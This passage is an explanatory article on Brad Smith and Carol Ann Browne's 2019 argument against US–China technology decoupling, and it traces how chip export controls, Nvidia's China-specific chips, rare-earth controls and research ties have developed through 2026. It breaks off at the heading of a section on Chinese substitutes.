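# Brad Smith's "bipolar tech world" argument on US–China technology decoupling

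## What did Smith and Browne argue in 2019?

In *Tools and Weapons* (2019), a book about technology and public policy, Microsoft president Brad Smith and Carol Ann Browne, a communications director at the company, argue against technological decoupling between the United States and China. They make this argument in the fourteenth chapter, which describes a "bipolar tech world" where the two countries are the leading makers and users of digital technology. Most of the book's chapters concern other matters, such as surveillance, privacy, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

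Such a cut is commonly called decoupling, the deliberate ending of trade, investment, research and supply ties between two economies. Decoupling can be full, ending nearly all of these ties, or partial, ending only chosen ones. *Symbiosis and Strife*, a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the word as already one of the "watchwords of the day" in both Washington and Beijing.

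### The quarrel of 2018 and 2019

The book came out in September 2019, during a fast-moving dispute between the United States and China. Segal (2019), who directed the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute, described the American side. The Trump administration had placed 25 percent tariffs (taxes on imports) on products that benefited from "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan to upgrade its manufacturing. In August 2018 Congress had given a government committee wider powers to examine foreign investments in American firms, including minority stakes. The Commerce Department was also revising export rules.

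Export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence to do so. Many of them cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. For example, software that steadies a delivery drone can also steady an armed one. According to Rittener and Roberts, two policy executives at the chip maker Intel, the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018, gave the Commerce Department authority over "emerging and foundational technologies". Which technologies these were remained undecided, and that November the department requested public comment on the question in its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). Artificial intelligence was an awkward candidate for control. Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, told the department that it was a "general purpose"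 technology that could be used in nearly every part of the economy.

The harshest measure targeted Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones. In May 2019 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List. The list covers foreign organisations that BIS reasonably believes are involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, according to Thompson Hine's *Huawei Technologies Co Ltd and 68 Affiliates Added to BIS Entity List* (2019), a law firm's notice to clients. Huawei's suppliers now needed a licence to sell it any item subject to American export rules, even the most ordinary. They could rarely expect to get one because applications faced a "presumption of denial", as another law firm, Covington, warned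 in *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019). BIS added 46 more affiliates in August.

### The chapter's argument

Smith and Browne open the chapter with President Xi Jinping's September 2015 visit to Microsoft's campus near Seattle, where Smith was among the hosts, as de León (2021) recounts in a detailed Spanish summary of the book. About 30 American and Chinese technology executives posed with Xi for a photograph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet security a priority, Chinese president tells technology executives* (2015). The American companies wanted better access to the Chinese market, but the chapter's first pages also cover espionage. A few months before the visit, news had broken that Chinese hackers had copied the personal data of more than 21 million Americans from a US government personnel office.

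The first premise is that China and the United States are the world's largest consumers and suppliers of information technology, as GZERO Media, a world politics news company, put it when presenting the book. Other countries buy from both, so a break would affect countries well beyond the two.

Smith and Browne also criticise both countries over market access. China has kept out companies such as Google and Facebook and favoured local suppliers. American technology firms often have to enter through joint ventures with Chinese partners, which are hard to run in a fast-moving and complicated industry. Local rivals don't face this requirement, and De León reports that Smith and Browne consider it an effective barrier to entry. They name Apple as the exception, with revenues in China about three times those of Intel, which ranks second among American companies there. Under Trump, the United States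 also put up barriers against Chinese firms.

Smith and Browne concede that protection does not explain everything, because American companies also misjudged what Chinese customers wanted. They include Microsoft, whose products designed for Americans failed in China. Alibaba did better than Amazon in online shopping, and WeChat did better than the American messaging services, partly because they knew their users. Microsoft had more success with products that its own staff in China made for the Chinese market. One was the chatbot Xiaoice, which had 660 million users according to Spencer's *Much more than a chatbot* (2018), published on a Microsoft news site. If American companies failed in China partly because they misjudged customers' tastes, no trade deal will remove that cause, and poor sales are weaker evidence of unfair treatment than they seem.

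Smith and Browne also see a difference in values between the Chinese government, which emphasizes public order, and Western governments, which emphasize individual rights. Drawing on Henry Kissinger's writing on China, they trace this difference to Confucian and Greek thought. It had affected Microsoft, which lost its email business in China after declining to keep the service on servers there because of the risk to users' rights.

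The last premise is that China is a vital part of the supply chain for American technology products. Smith and Browne conclude that policymakers who want an iron curtain down the middle of the Pacific would find it hard to build. Gardels had already used the curtain image in *The Digital Curtain Descends*, where he describes China's censorship system as the first part of the curtain and the Trump administration as drawing it further.

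Smith expanded on the point in interviews around publication. He told Bloomberg that a product from an American company in all probability contains inventions from Silicon Valley "as well as Bangalore and Beijing", and from Dublin, London, Toronto and Melbourne. He told Alex Kliment of GZERO Media, which Microsoft sponsors, that almost any piece of hardware has a fairly high probability of involving some Chinese manufacturing. He thought a digital iron curtain might be impossible, but "even if that were possible", he said in Kliment's *What Chernobyl Can Teach Tech*, it would probably do more to hold back a country like the United States, which would lose research that others would go on using.

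The second claim rests on two losses. Technology companies would lose access to the researchers, engineers and factories in the rival country. They would also lose foreign customers, who help cover the cost of research and infrastructure. Smith and Browne think a company can't lead the world if it sells only at home. If the US and Chinese governments keep calling each other's products untrustworthy, other countries may believe both and buy elsewhere. This was a practical worry for Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, highlighted an anecdote from the book in which a Trump adviser asks Smith why an American company would not help its government spy on people abroad. Smith responded by asking whether Trump's hotels would spy on their foreign guests.

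The argument about inputs has a gap, because only one of the seven places Smith listed for Bloomberg is in China. A technological split between the United States and China would leave Bangalore, Dublin, London, Toronto and Melbourne on the American side, or at least free to deal with it. The list therefore shows that the United States depends on foreigners, but not how much it depends on the Chinese. Segal had made a similar case some months earlier in an interview, the Carnegie Council's *A U.S.-China Tech Cold War?* (2019). He said that the United States would never beat China on scale and so had to cooperate on scientific discovery "with the Europeans and others". Someone could accept that argument and still favour considerable decoupling from China.

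Others thought technology flowed mainly from the West to China. In *Compete, Contest, and Collaborate*, a chapter in an Aspen Institute volume, Manuel, Singh and Paine (2020) wrote that China "systematically extracts advanced technology from the West". By their account it does so lawfully, by mining open-source databases, investing in advanced companies and making technology transfer a condition of doing business, and unlawfully, by cybertheft and industrial espionage. In their own chapter, Smith and Browne accept the concern of both parties in Washington about transfers that could strengthen China's military and economy, and warn only against simple answers to complex questions. But Smith bases his case for openness on what the United States takes in, while Manuel and colleagues focus on what flows out, so neither argument alone is enough to show whether the country gains on balance.

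Smith and Browne end the chapter by calling for a steadier relationship between the United States and China. They also call for more education and cultural contact, because they think Americans in particular understand China too little. They do not expect the two governments to agree on everything. In the book's conclusion, they write that privacy, free expression and human rights lack global support, and they look first to democracies to work together on these issues.

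### Two meanings of "bipolar"

Smith and Browne use "bipolar" to describe a world in which two powers lead in technology but still trade, share suppliers and hire each other's graduates. A "bipolar tech world" can also mean two closed systems with little passing between them, and in their chapter they argue against letting that happen. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) describes this second possibility as a "Silicon Curtain" between a sphere led by the United States and its Western allies and another led by China.

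The United States and China can lead the world in technology without closing themselves off from each other. Leadership depends on how much each country makes and buys compared with everyone else, while closure depends on the ties between the two. The Cold War also had two poles, but TechCentral, a South African technology news site, noted that the Soviet Union was never as deeply integrated into the global market economy as China. In the same article, it cited Britain's reluctance to shut Huawei out of Western 5G networks as a sign that countries were less willing to pick sides than they had been in the 1940s and 1950s.

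A market can also be closed to foreign websites but open to foreign capital, and partial decoupling may leave it that way for years. MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, described a "fundamental paradox" in which people, money and ideas crossed the Pacific as never before, while companies and the internet stayed divided along national borders. Google was an example of both. Its services had largely stayed outside China, but in 2015 it bought a minority share in Mobvoi, its first direct investment in a Chinese start-up.

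Having two technology powers of nearly equal strength still makes it somewhat more likely that they will separate. A country has more reason to fear depending on one near-equal than on many smaller partners, and each new restriction gives the other side a reason to find its own supplies. Governments can resist this tendency, and Smith and Browne wrote to persuade them to do so.

### Controls by product and controls by user

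Smith accepted export controls but wanted to change how they worked. In the Bloomberg interview he said he expected a new generation of them, which he called "sensible". He argued that sensitive technology with military uses often has important civilian ones too, so the rules should depend on who the users are and how they use it. Smith and Browne make the same proposal in the chapter: allow the export of certain technologies, but limit particular uses and users. They also ask officials to make distinctions that the debate tended to blur. These separate dual-use technology from other technology, secret knowledge from public knowledge, and fields such as microprocessors, where intellectual property matters a great deal, from software, where they think it matters less. By that reasoning, chips would be among the stronger candidates for control, and the United States began to restrict the most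 advanced ones three years later.

Facial recognition shows the difference between the two kinds of rule. Cosson (2019) noted in a review in *Tool Without A Handle* that the book describes how the technology helps diagnose DiGeorge syndrome, a disease that mainly affects people of colour. Police can use much the same software to identify a dissident in a crowd.

Suppose Washington required a licence to send China any program above a set level of accuracy. A children's hospital in Shanghai would face the same barrier as a police department, and both could get a program just below that level without a licence. Within a year or two, ordinary products might exceed the level, so the rule would cover goods anyone can buy elsewhere. Microsoft (2020) made these complaints in a joint proposal with OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company, arguing that rules based on performance alone would block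 good uses along with bad ones, go out of date quickly and let foreign competitors take the lost sales.

Under a rule based on the user and the use, the hospital gets the program for diagnosis and the police department does not get it for surveillance. This is plainly the better result if the seller can find out who the customer is and what happens after the sale, but often it cannot. The hospital may share its copy, or the buyer may be a front for someone else. Microsoft conceded that this information can be hard to get and proposed building the checks into the technology, with software that verifies identity and hardware that runs only authorised code. Cloud software makes the checks somewhat easier to enforce, because the program stays on the provider's machines and the provider can cut a customer off. It also puts providers, of which Microsoft is one of the largest, in the position of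 enforcing the rule.

The choice was never quite as stark as Smith's image of a scalpel or a meat cleaver. The Commerce Department noted in its request for comment that the 2018 law already required it to consider "the potential end-uses and end-users" of a technology. Later proposals combined both methods. In July 2024, BIS (2024) proposed new restrictions on certain facial recognition technologies as products, and on a far wider range of goods when the buyer was a police or security agency in a country under an American arms embargo. Exports of the listed surveillance products to NATO allies and a few other friendly countries would not have needed licences, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. A mixed rule like this gives customs officers a product they can identify while still taking some account of the buyer.

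### The Huawei remark

Smith's best-known comment of that autumn concerned Huawei. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Microsoft Says Trump Is Treating Huawei Unfairly* (2019) reported his view that the American government's treatment of the company was un-American, though that word is the reporter's paraphrase. The magazine quoted his demand that such measures have a "sound basis in fact, logic, and the rule of law". Smith said that when Microsoft asked officials to explain themselves, they often answered, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". He replied that they should show what they knew and let others judge. He compared letting a technology company sell products but not buy chips or an operating system to letting a hotel open without beds in the rooms.

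A Microsoft spokeswoman soon described Smith's comments more mildly. She told Deng that he had been talking about consistent principles, due process and transparency before any government imposes heavy sanctions on a company (*Trump's blacklisting of Huawei is unfair and un-American, Microsoft president says*, *South China Morning Post*).

The government had given some reasons in public. In the rule that listed Huawei, BIS cited a federal indictment and said it was adding the affiliates because Huawei would otherwise probably use them to evade the restrictions. But an indictment is an accusation, and Smith wanted the evidence for the broader claim that Huawei threatened national security. Officials may have had good grounds for keeping that evidence secret, but Smith's complaint was that outsiders could not tell whether they did.

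The Huawei case seems at odds with Smith's preference for controls based on the user, because the Entity List restricts exports to named customers. But the licence requirement for Huawei covered all items subject to the export rules, whatever their use, so it applied to Windows on a consumer laptop as well as to parts for a mobile network. A rule can therefore target a specific user without distinguishing between products. Smith's position makes sense only if controls take account of both user and use, and if the government has to show its reasons for choosing the user.

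### Microsoft's interest

Huawei, a Microsoft customer, sold Windows laptops, as Bloomberg Businessweek noted alongside Smith's remarks. The magazine added that the Commerce Department was considering limits on exports of artificial intelligence and quantum computing, two fields in which Microsoft had invested heavily. Cosson, who had worked at Microsoft on its China problems in 2006, thought well of the book, though he compared it to the kind that political candidates publish before an election, "but for a corporation".

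China was a small market for Microsoft, however. It had about 18 percent of the world's people but brought in 1.8 percent of the company's global sales. Smith gave the sales figure in a January 2020 talk on the risk of a technology cold war, which Bloomberg News covered in *U.S.-China divisions risk tech 'cold war'* (2020). Microsoft therefore had no great need to defend its existing trade in China, but it had plenty to gain if the market opened.

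Research was probably Microsoft's larger interest in China. The company opened a laboratory in Beijing, Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998. According to The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, it grew into Microsoft's largest research and development centre outside the United States, with more than 300 scientists and engineers. In 2011, according to Microsoft's own chronology, the company opened a Beijing headquarters for its research and development group, with room for 5,000 employees. Smith wanted academic research to keep crossing borders, and he mentioned Microsoft Research Asia when he said so.

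Smith's argument could still be right, and he knew from experience, as most officials did not, how an American product draws on Chinese engineers. His evidence is weakest for the chapter's claim about the United States. He could speak with authority about what the laboratory did for Microsoft, but that may differ from what it did for the country. A discovery made in Beijing may reach Microsoft's products first, while the people who made it can still take their skills to a Chinese competitor.

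## How far have chip export controls divided the two countries' technology?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best artificial intelligence chips, and the tools for making them, out of China. It has changed the rules several times, sometimes to tighten them and sometimes to allow sales. The two countries still trade a great deal of other technology, so the controls are a test only of partial decoupling. Because neither government has attempted full decoupling, Smith and Browne's claim that it could hardly be done remains untested, although the effort needed to enforce even these narrow controls is some evidence for it.

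### The official case

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the new approach in a speech in September 2022. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He also used the phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few important technologies and ordinary trade in the rest.

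On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Their stated aim was to restrict China's access to advanced computing for "military modernization", including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence gathering and surveillance. Most licence applications would face a presumption of denial. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips, and Americans needed a licence to support the production of such chips in China even when they could not tell what the chips were for.

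Smith had wanted controls that depended on the user and the use. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian and military industry, so an exporter often cannot know where a product will end up. This is a strong argument for controlling the chip itself, at least where a civilian buyer can easily pass it on. Officials still made some distinctions between users. They would consider equipment for factories in China case by case if the owner had its headquarters in the United States or a friendly country. They also issued a temporary licence for limited manufacturing in China of goods for use elsewhere, to avoid suddenly disrupting the supply chain.

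In April 2023 Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, rejected a full separation of the two economies, saying it would be "disastrous for both countries" and would destabilise the rest of the world. The administration agreed with Smith and Browne on that point.

### The A100, the A800 and the H20

Under the 2022 US export rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also had a performance score of 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another.

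The A100 met both tests. Nvidia's data sheet lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, with the same processing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. The slower links put it outside the rule. Fortune (2023) described Nvidia's 800 series as a way to circumvent the controls, while CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that such designs were legal.

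A year later officials had concluded that chips like these could train AI models nearly as well as the ones they had restricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test, so a score of 4,800 alone meant that a data-centre chip needed a full licence. That covered the A800. In a filing to investors, Nvidia (2023) also listed the more powerful H100 and H800, along with the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that the government told Nvidia on 23 October that the limits on its data-centre chips applied at once.

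If the 2023 rule had only dropped the link test, buyers could still have got around the controls by combining many smaller chips. The rule therefore added "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 now needed a full licence too. For a middle band of chips below that level, the exporter had to notify the government 25 days before shipping to China, and the government could refuse. This band covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

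Nvidia then designed the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives 2,368, just under the middle band's first limit of 2,400. To stay under the second limit, on density, Nvidia used the same piece of silicon as in the H100, about 814 square millimetres, but left only 78 of its 144 processing blocks working. The idle area still counts towards the chip's size, which lowers the density to about 2.9. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, observed that Nvidia had placed its new China chips right at the limits for performance and density.

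| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The H20's links are faster than those of the A100, which the United States had restricted partly for its link speed. The H20's memory is also very fast, at 4 terabytes per second, and neither rule limited memory speed. That speed matters a great deal for inference, which is running a model after training, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's numbers from memory. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, the H20 was 20 percent faster at inference than the H100, which remained off limits.

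When export controls set a threshold, a company that wants to keep its customers will build a product that falls within the limit. This is a weakness if the purpose is to deny China computing power of every kind, but less of one if the purpose is to slow the training of the largest models, since the H20 had less than half the A100's performance score. Cutting all ties would make a threshold unnecessary, but it would also stop the sale of ordinary laptops and gaming cards. Officials tried to avoid that in the 2023 rule, and CSET noted that this was why they treated chips not meant for data centres more lightly.

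### Selling the H20 and the H200

The H20 was at first outside the controls, but in April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

Trump went further on 8 December 2025. According to the legal news site JD Supra, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and its rival AMD a comparable chip, for a 25 percent fee. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score.

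In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The limits now included memory speed, which had helped the H20. Chips must be independently tested in the United States before export, among other conditions. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

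Few chips moved, however, even after Washington partly reopened the trade, apparently because China was not buying. On the day of the change, David Sacks, a White House adviser, said China was rejecting the H200, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), even though the US had approved sales, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Kessler does not seem to have been stalling. Three people told The Information that he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

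### Chips that China rents

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, and to buyers anywhere else if they or their parent company had their headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese firm therefore needed a licence to buy chips for a subsidiary's data centre abroad. It could still rent them from a cloud provider, and CSET expected at the time that this would be one of the next things the government addressed.

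That took three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's notice to clients, puts the limit at a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

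This rule comes closer than the earlier ones to what Smith asked for in 2019, because it depends on who the customer is and what they do. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence.) In the same year, the government eased the sale of chips to China and restricted their rental abroad. The rule also formally ended the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced.

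As of December 2026, China can obtain H200-class chips under individual licences, while more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. The controls on chipmaking tools also remain; the Bureau of Industry and Security revised them in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

### What still ties the two countries together

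China has its own export controls, and they work because American industry needs Chinese materials. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it did the same for seven rare earths, and some carmakers outside China soon had to stop production for lack of magnets.

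That October Beijing announced a much broader scheme, which would have covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. It resembled the American rules that cover foreign chips made with American technology. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, and China suspended the October measures for a year. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed ones. Each government had found that the other could hurt it quickly, so each had a good reason to avoid a full break, at least until it finds other suppliers.

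Ordinary manufacturing ties have weakened but are still extensive. Trade in goods between the two countries fell from about $580 billion in 2024 to a little over $400 billion in 2025. Apple, which Smith and Browne use as their example of American success in China, has moved some iPhone assembly to India but still makes most of its phones in China.

Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, used citations in American and Chinese patents to measure the exchange of ideas between the two countries. They defined the countries as fully integrated if inventors cited the other country's patents as readily as their own, and fully decoupled if they cited only their own. They found that integration rose steadily over the first two decades of the century, while China's dependence on American technology grew in the first decade and shrank in the second. So when Smith and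 Browne were writing, the two countries' inventors were drawing more on each other's work, despite the trade dispute. The study can't show what the chip controls did, because the controls came later and an inventor can cite a patent without being able to buy the product.

The two governments are also talking about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an official AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Such talks are weak evidence of integration, since Washington and Moscow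 set up a hotline in 1963 when they traded very little.

### What has come apart

The two countries' technology has divided most clearly in the most advanced computing hardware, and the Chinese government now helps to maintain that division. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In September, they told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that the government had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

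The American controls explain only part of this division, since "Made in China 2025" came seven years before them. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* predicts that Beijing will keep favouring domestic chips through its purchasing rules whatever the United States does. If so, lifting the controls would restore some sales but not China's earlier dependence on American chips.

AI services and investment have separated as well. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic, another American AI company, barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they were based. Since January 2025 American investors have had to report or avoid certain investments in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. But the separation of AI models is mostly one-way. Chinese developers publish many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download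 and run, and American companies use them. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, from the Chinese firm Alibaba.

### Have other countries had to choose?

Two important allies, the Netherlands and Japan, partly followed the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking tools. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which are the only ones that can print the most advanced chips, out of China since 2019. In 2023 it also began to require licences for some of ASML's older models, and Japan put controls on 23 types of equipment. Neither country's rules named China, and both countries continued to sell it less advanced tools. China was ASML's largest market in 2024.

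The Gulf states had more room to bargain. The 2023 rule had imposed licence requirements on exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips each, on conditions that included security and reporting requirements. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the Financial Times in 2023 that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. But the Emirates' mobile operators kept their Huawei equipment.

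Telecommunications networks show a similar mixture. In 2019 TechCentral cited Britain's reluctance to exclude Huawei, but the following year Britain ordered the company's equipment out of its 5G networks by the end of 2027. Many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia kept buying Huawei's equipment. Chinese AI models have spread even more easily, because users can download them without signing a contract with a Chinese supplier. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that new models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads over the preceding year from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, slightly more than American developers' share.

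Countries face growing pressure to choose between American and Chinese technology, though. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher than normal risk that chips will be passed on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules. None of this forbids countries from using Chinese technology alongside American, so a company in Kuala Lumpur can still run Qwen on Nvidia chips and reach its customers over a Huawei network.

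## Have the controls hurt the United States, as Smith warned?

The controls have cost American suppliers money and encouraged China to make its own chips, but so far they have held China back more than they have the United States. American companies have far more computing power, and in late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were still some months behind the best American ones. For chips, at least, the evidence is against Smith's prediction that a digital iron curtain would do more to hold back a country like the United States.

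Events since 2022 can't settle whether Smith was right, because he warned about a full break and the chip controls are a partial one. Nobody knows what would have happened without the controls, either. China wanted its own chip industry well before then, and American spending on AI would probably have soared anyway. But three possible harms from separation can be examined: American companies could lose the sales that fund their research, American laboratories could lose Chinese colleagues, and Chinese firms could develop substitutes that later compete with American products.

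### Lost sales and research budgets

Economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts have produced the fullest estimate of what suppliers lost. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) went through three American export lists by hand and found 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes. They used a commercial database to identify these organizations' American suppliers, then compared the suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after it.

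Share prices fell as soon as the government announced a listing. Over the next 20 days, the 156 suppliers in the share-price sample lost about 2.5 percent of their value, after allowing for general market movements. The loss averaged $857 million per company and totaled about $130 billion. Their revenue later fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, relative to the comparison group.

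The suppliers also gave up business that was still legal. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further controls or worried that a customer would pass goods on to a listed firm. The suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries within three years. This part of the study supports Smith, since controls on named buyers damaged trade well beyond those buyers.

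It is less clear that research suffered. Capital expenditure (spending on things like buildings and equipment) did not fall significantly, and the study has no separate measure of research budgets. The $130 billion is a drop in the companies' market value and doesn't measure lost research funding. Affected suppliers did find it harder to raise new money. Banks cut their term loans to these companies and charged them more, and Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli later found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds responded to the controls by selling shares in exporters to China. The share-price data end in 2022, however, so they hardly cover the chip rules of that October.

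Nvidia has lost more Chinese business to those rules than perhaps any other company. Washington began to require a licence for its H20 chip in April 2025. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder. It wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the next quarter, according to Alpha Spread's summary of the company's May call with investors. The licences granted in August 2025 brought in only about $60 million, according to the management's discussion in Nvidia's annual report.

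Nvidia's sales to customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, fell from $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025 to $19.7 billion in the following year, according to *Segment Information*, a note to the company's accounts. China's share of revenue fell from 19 percent to 9 percent. Sales of the H200 have done little to restore it. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of the quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. Secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the company's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 includes no data-centre chip sales to China.

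Yet Nvidia's research budget has kept growing. The company spent $18.5 billion on research and development in the year to January 2026, 43 percent more than the year before, even as its Chinese sales shrank. In the quarter to April 2026 it spent $6.3 billion, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, up 103 percent from a year earlier.

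The explanation is that Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand. Kress told investors in August 2026 that revenue would grow by about 70 percent in the year to January 2028 and that supply would limit that growth. The company has since raised the forecast to about 75 percent, as Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell most of what China doesn't buy to other customers. If demand elsewhere weakens, the loss of China will matter much more. Most of the suppliers in the New York Fed study never had so many other customers waiting to buy, so Smith's argument about lost sales is much stronger for them.

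### Losing Chinese colleagues

Other policies have done more than the chip controls to separate American and Chinese researchers. The controls do not stop them from writing papers together, and American export rules generally exempt basic research intended for publication. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage under which it prosecuted several academics. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened to revoke the visas of Chinese students.

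Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* counted about four times as many AI papers with both American and Chinese authors in 2021 as in 2010, more than for any other pair of countries. But the number rose by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest growth of the period. The total number of joint papers across the sciences began to decline at around the same time. The pandemic stopped most travel between the two countries, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to policy.

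The movement of researchers gives Smith somewhat better support. MacroPolo, which tracked researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference, found that the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 percent to 28 percent. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country.

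Most Chinese researchers already working in American AI seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's rising share of AI talent therefore probably comes more from the people it now trains and keeps at home than from researchers leaving the United States. American laboratories still lose out if those people would once have come to the United States, but the chip controls are at most a minor cause. American developers can also still read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, which full decoupling might prevent.

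### Chinese substitutes

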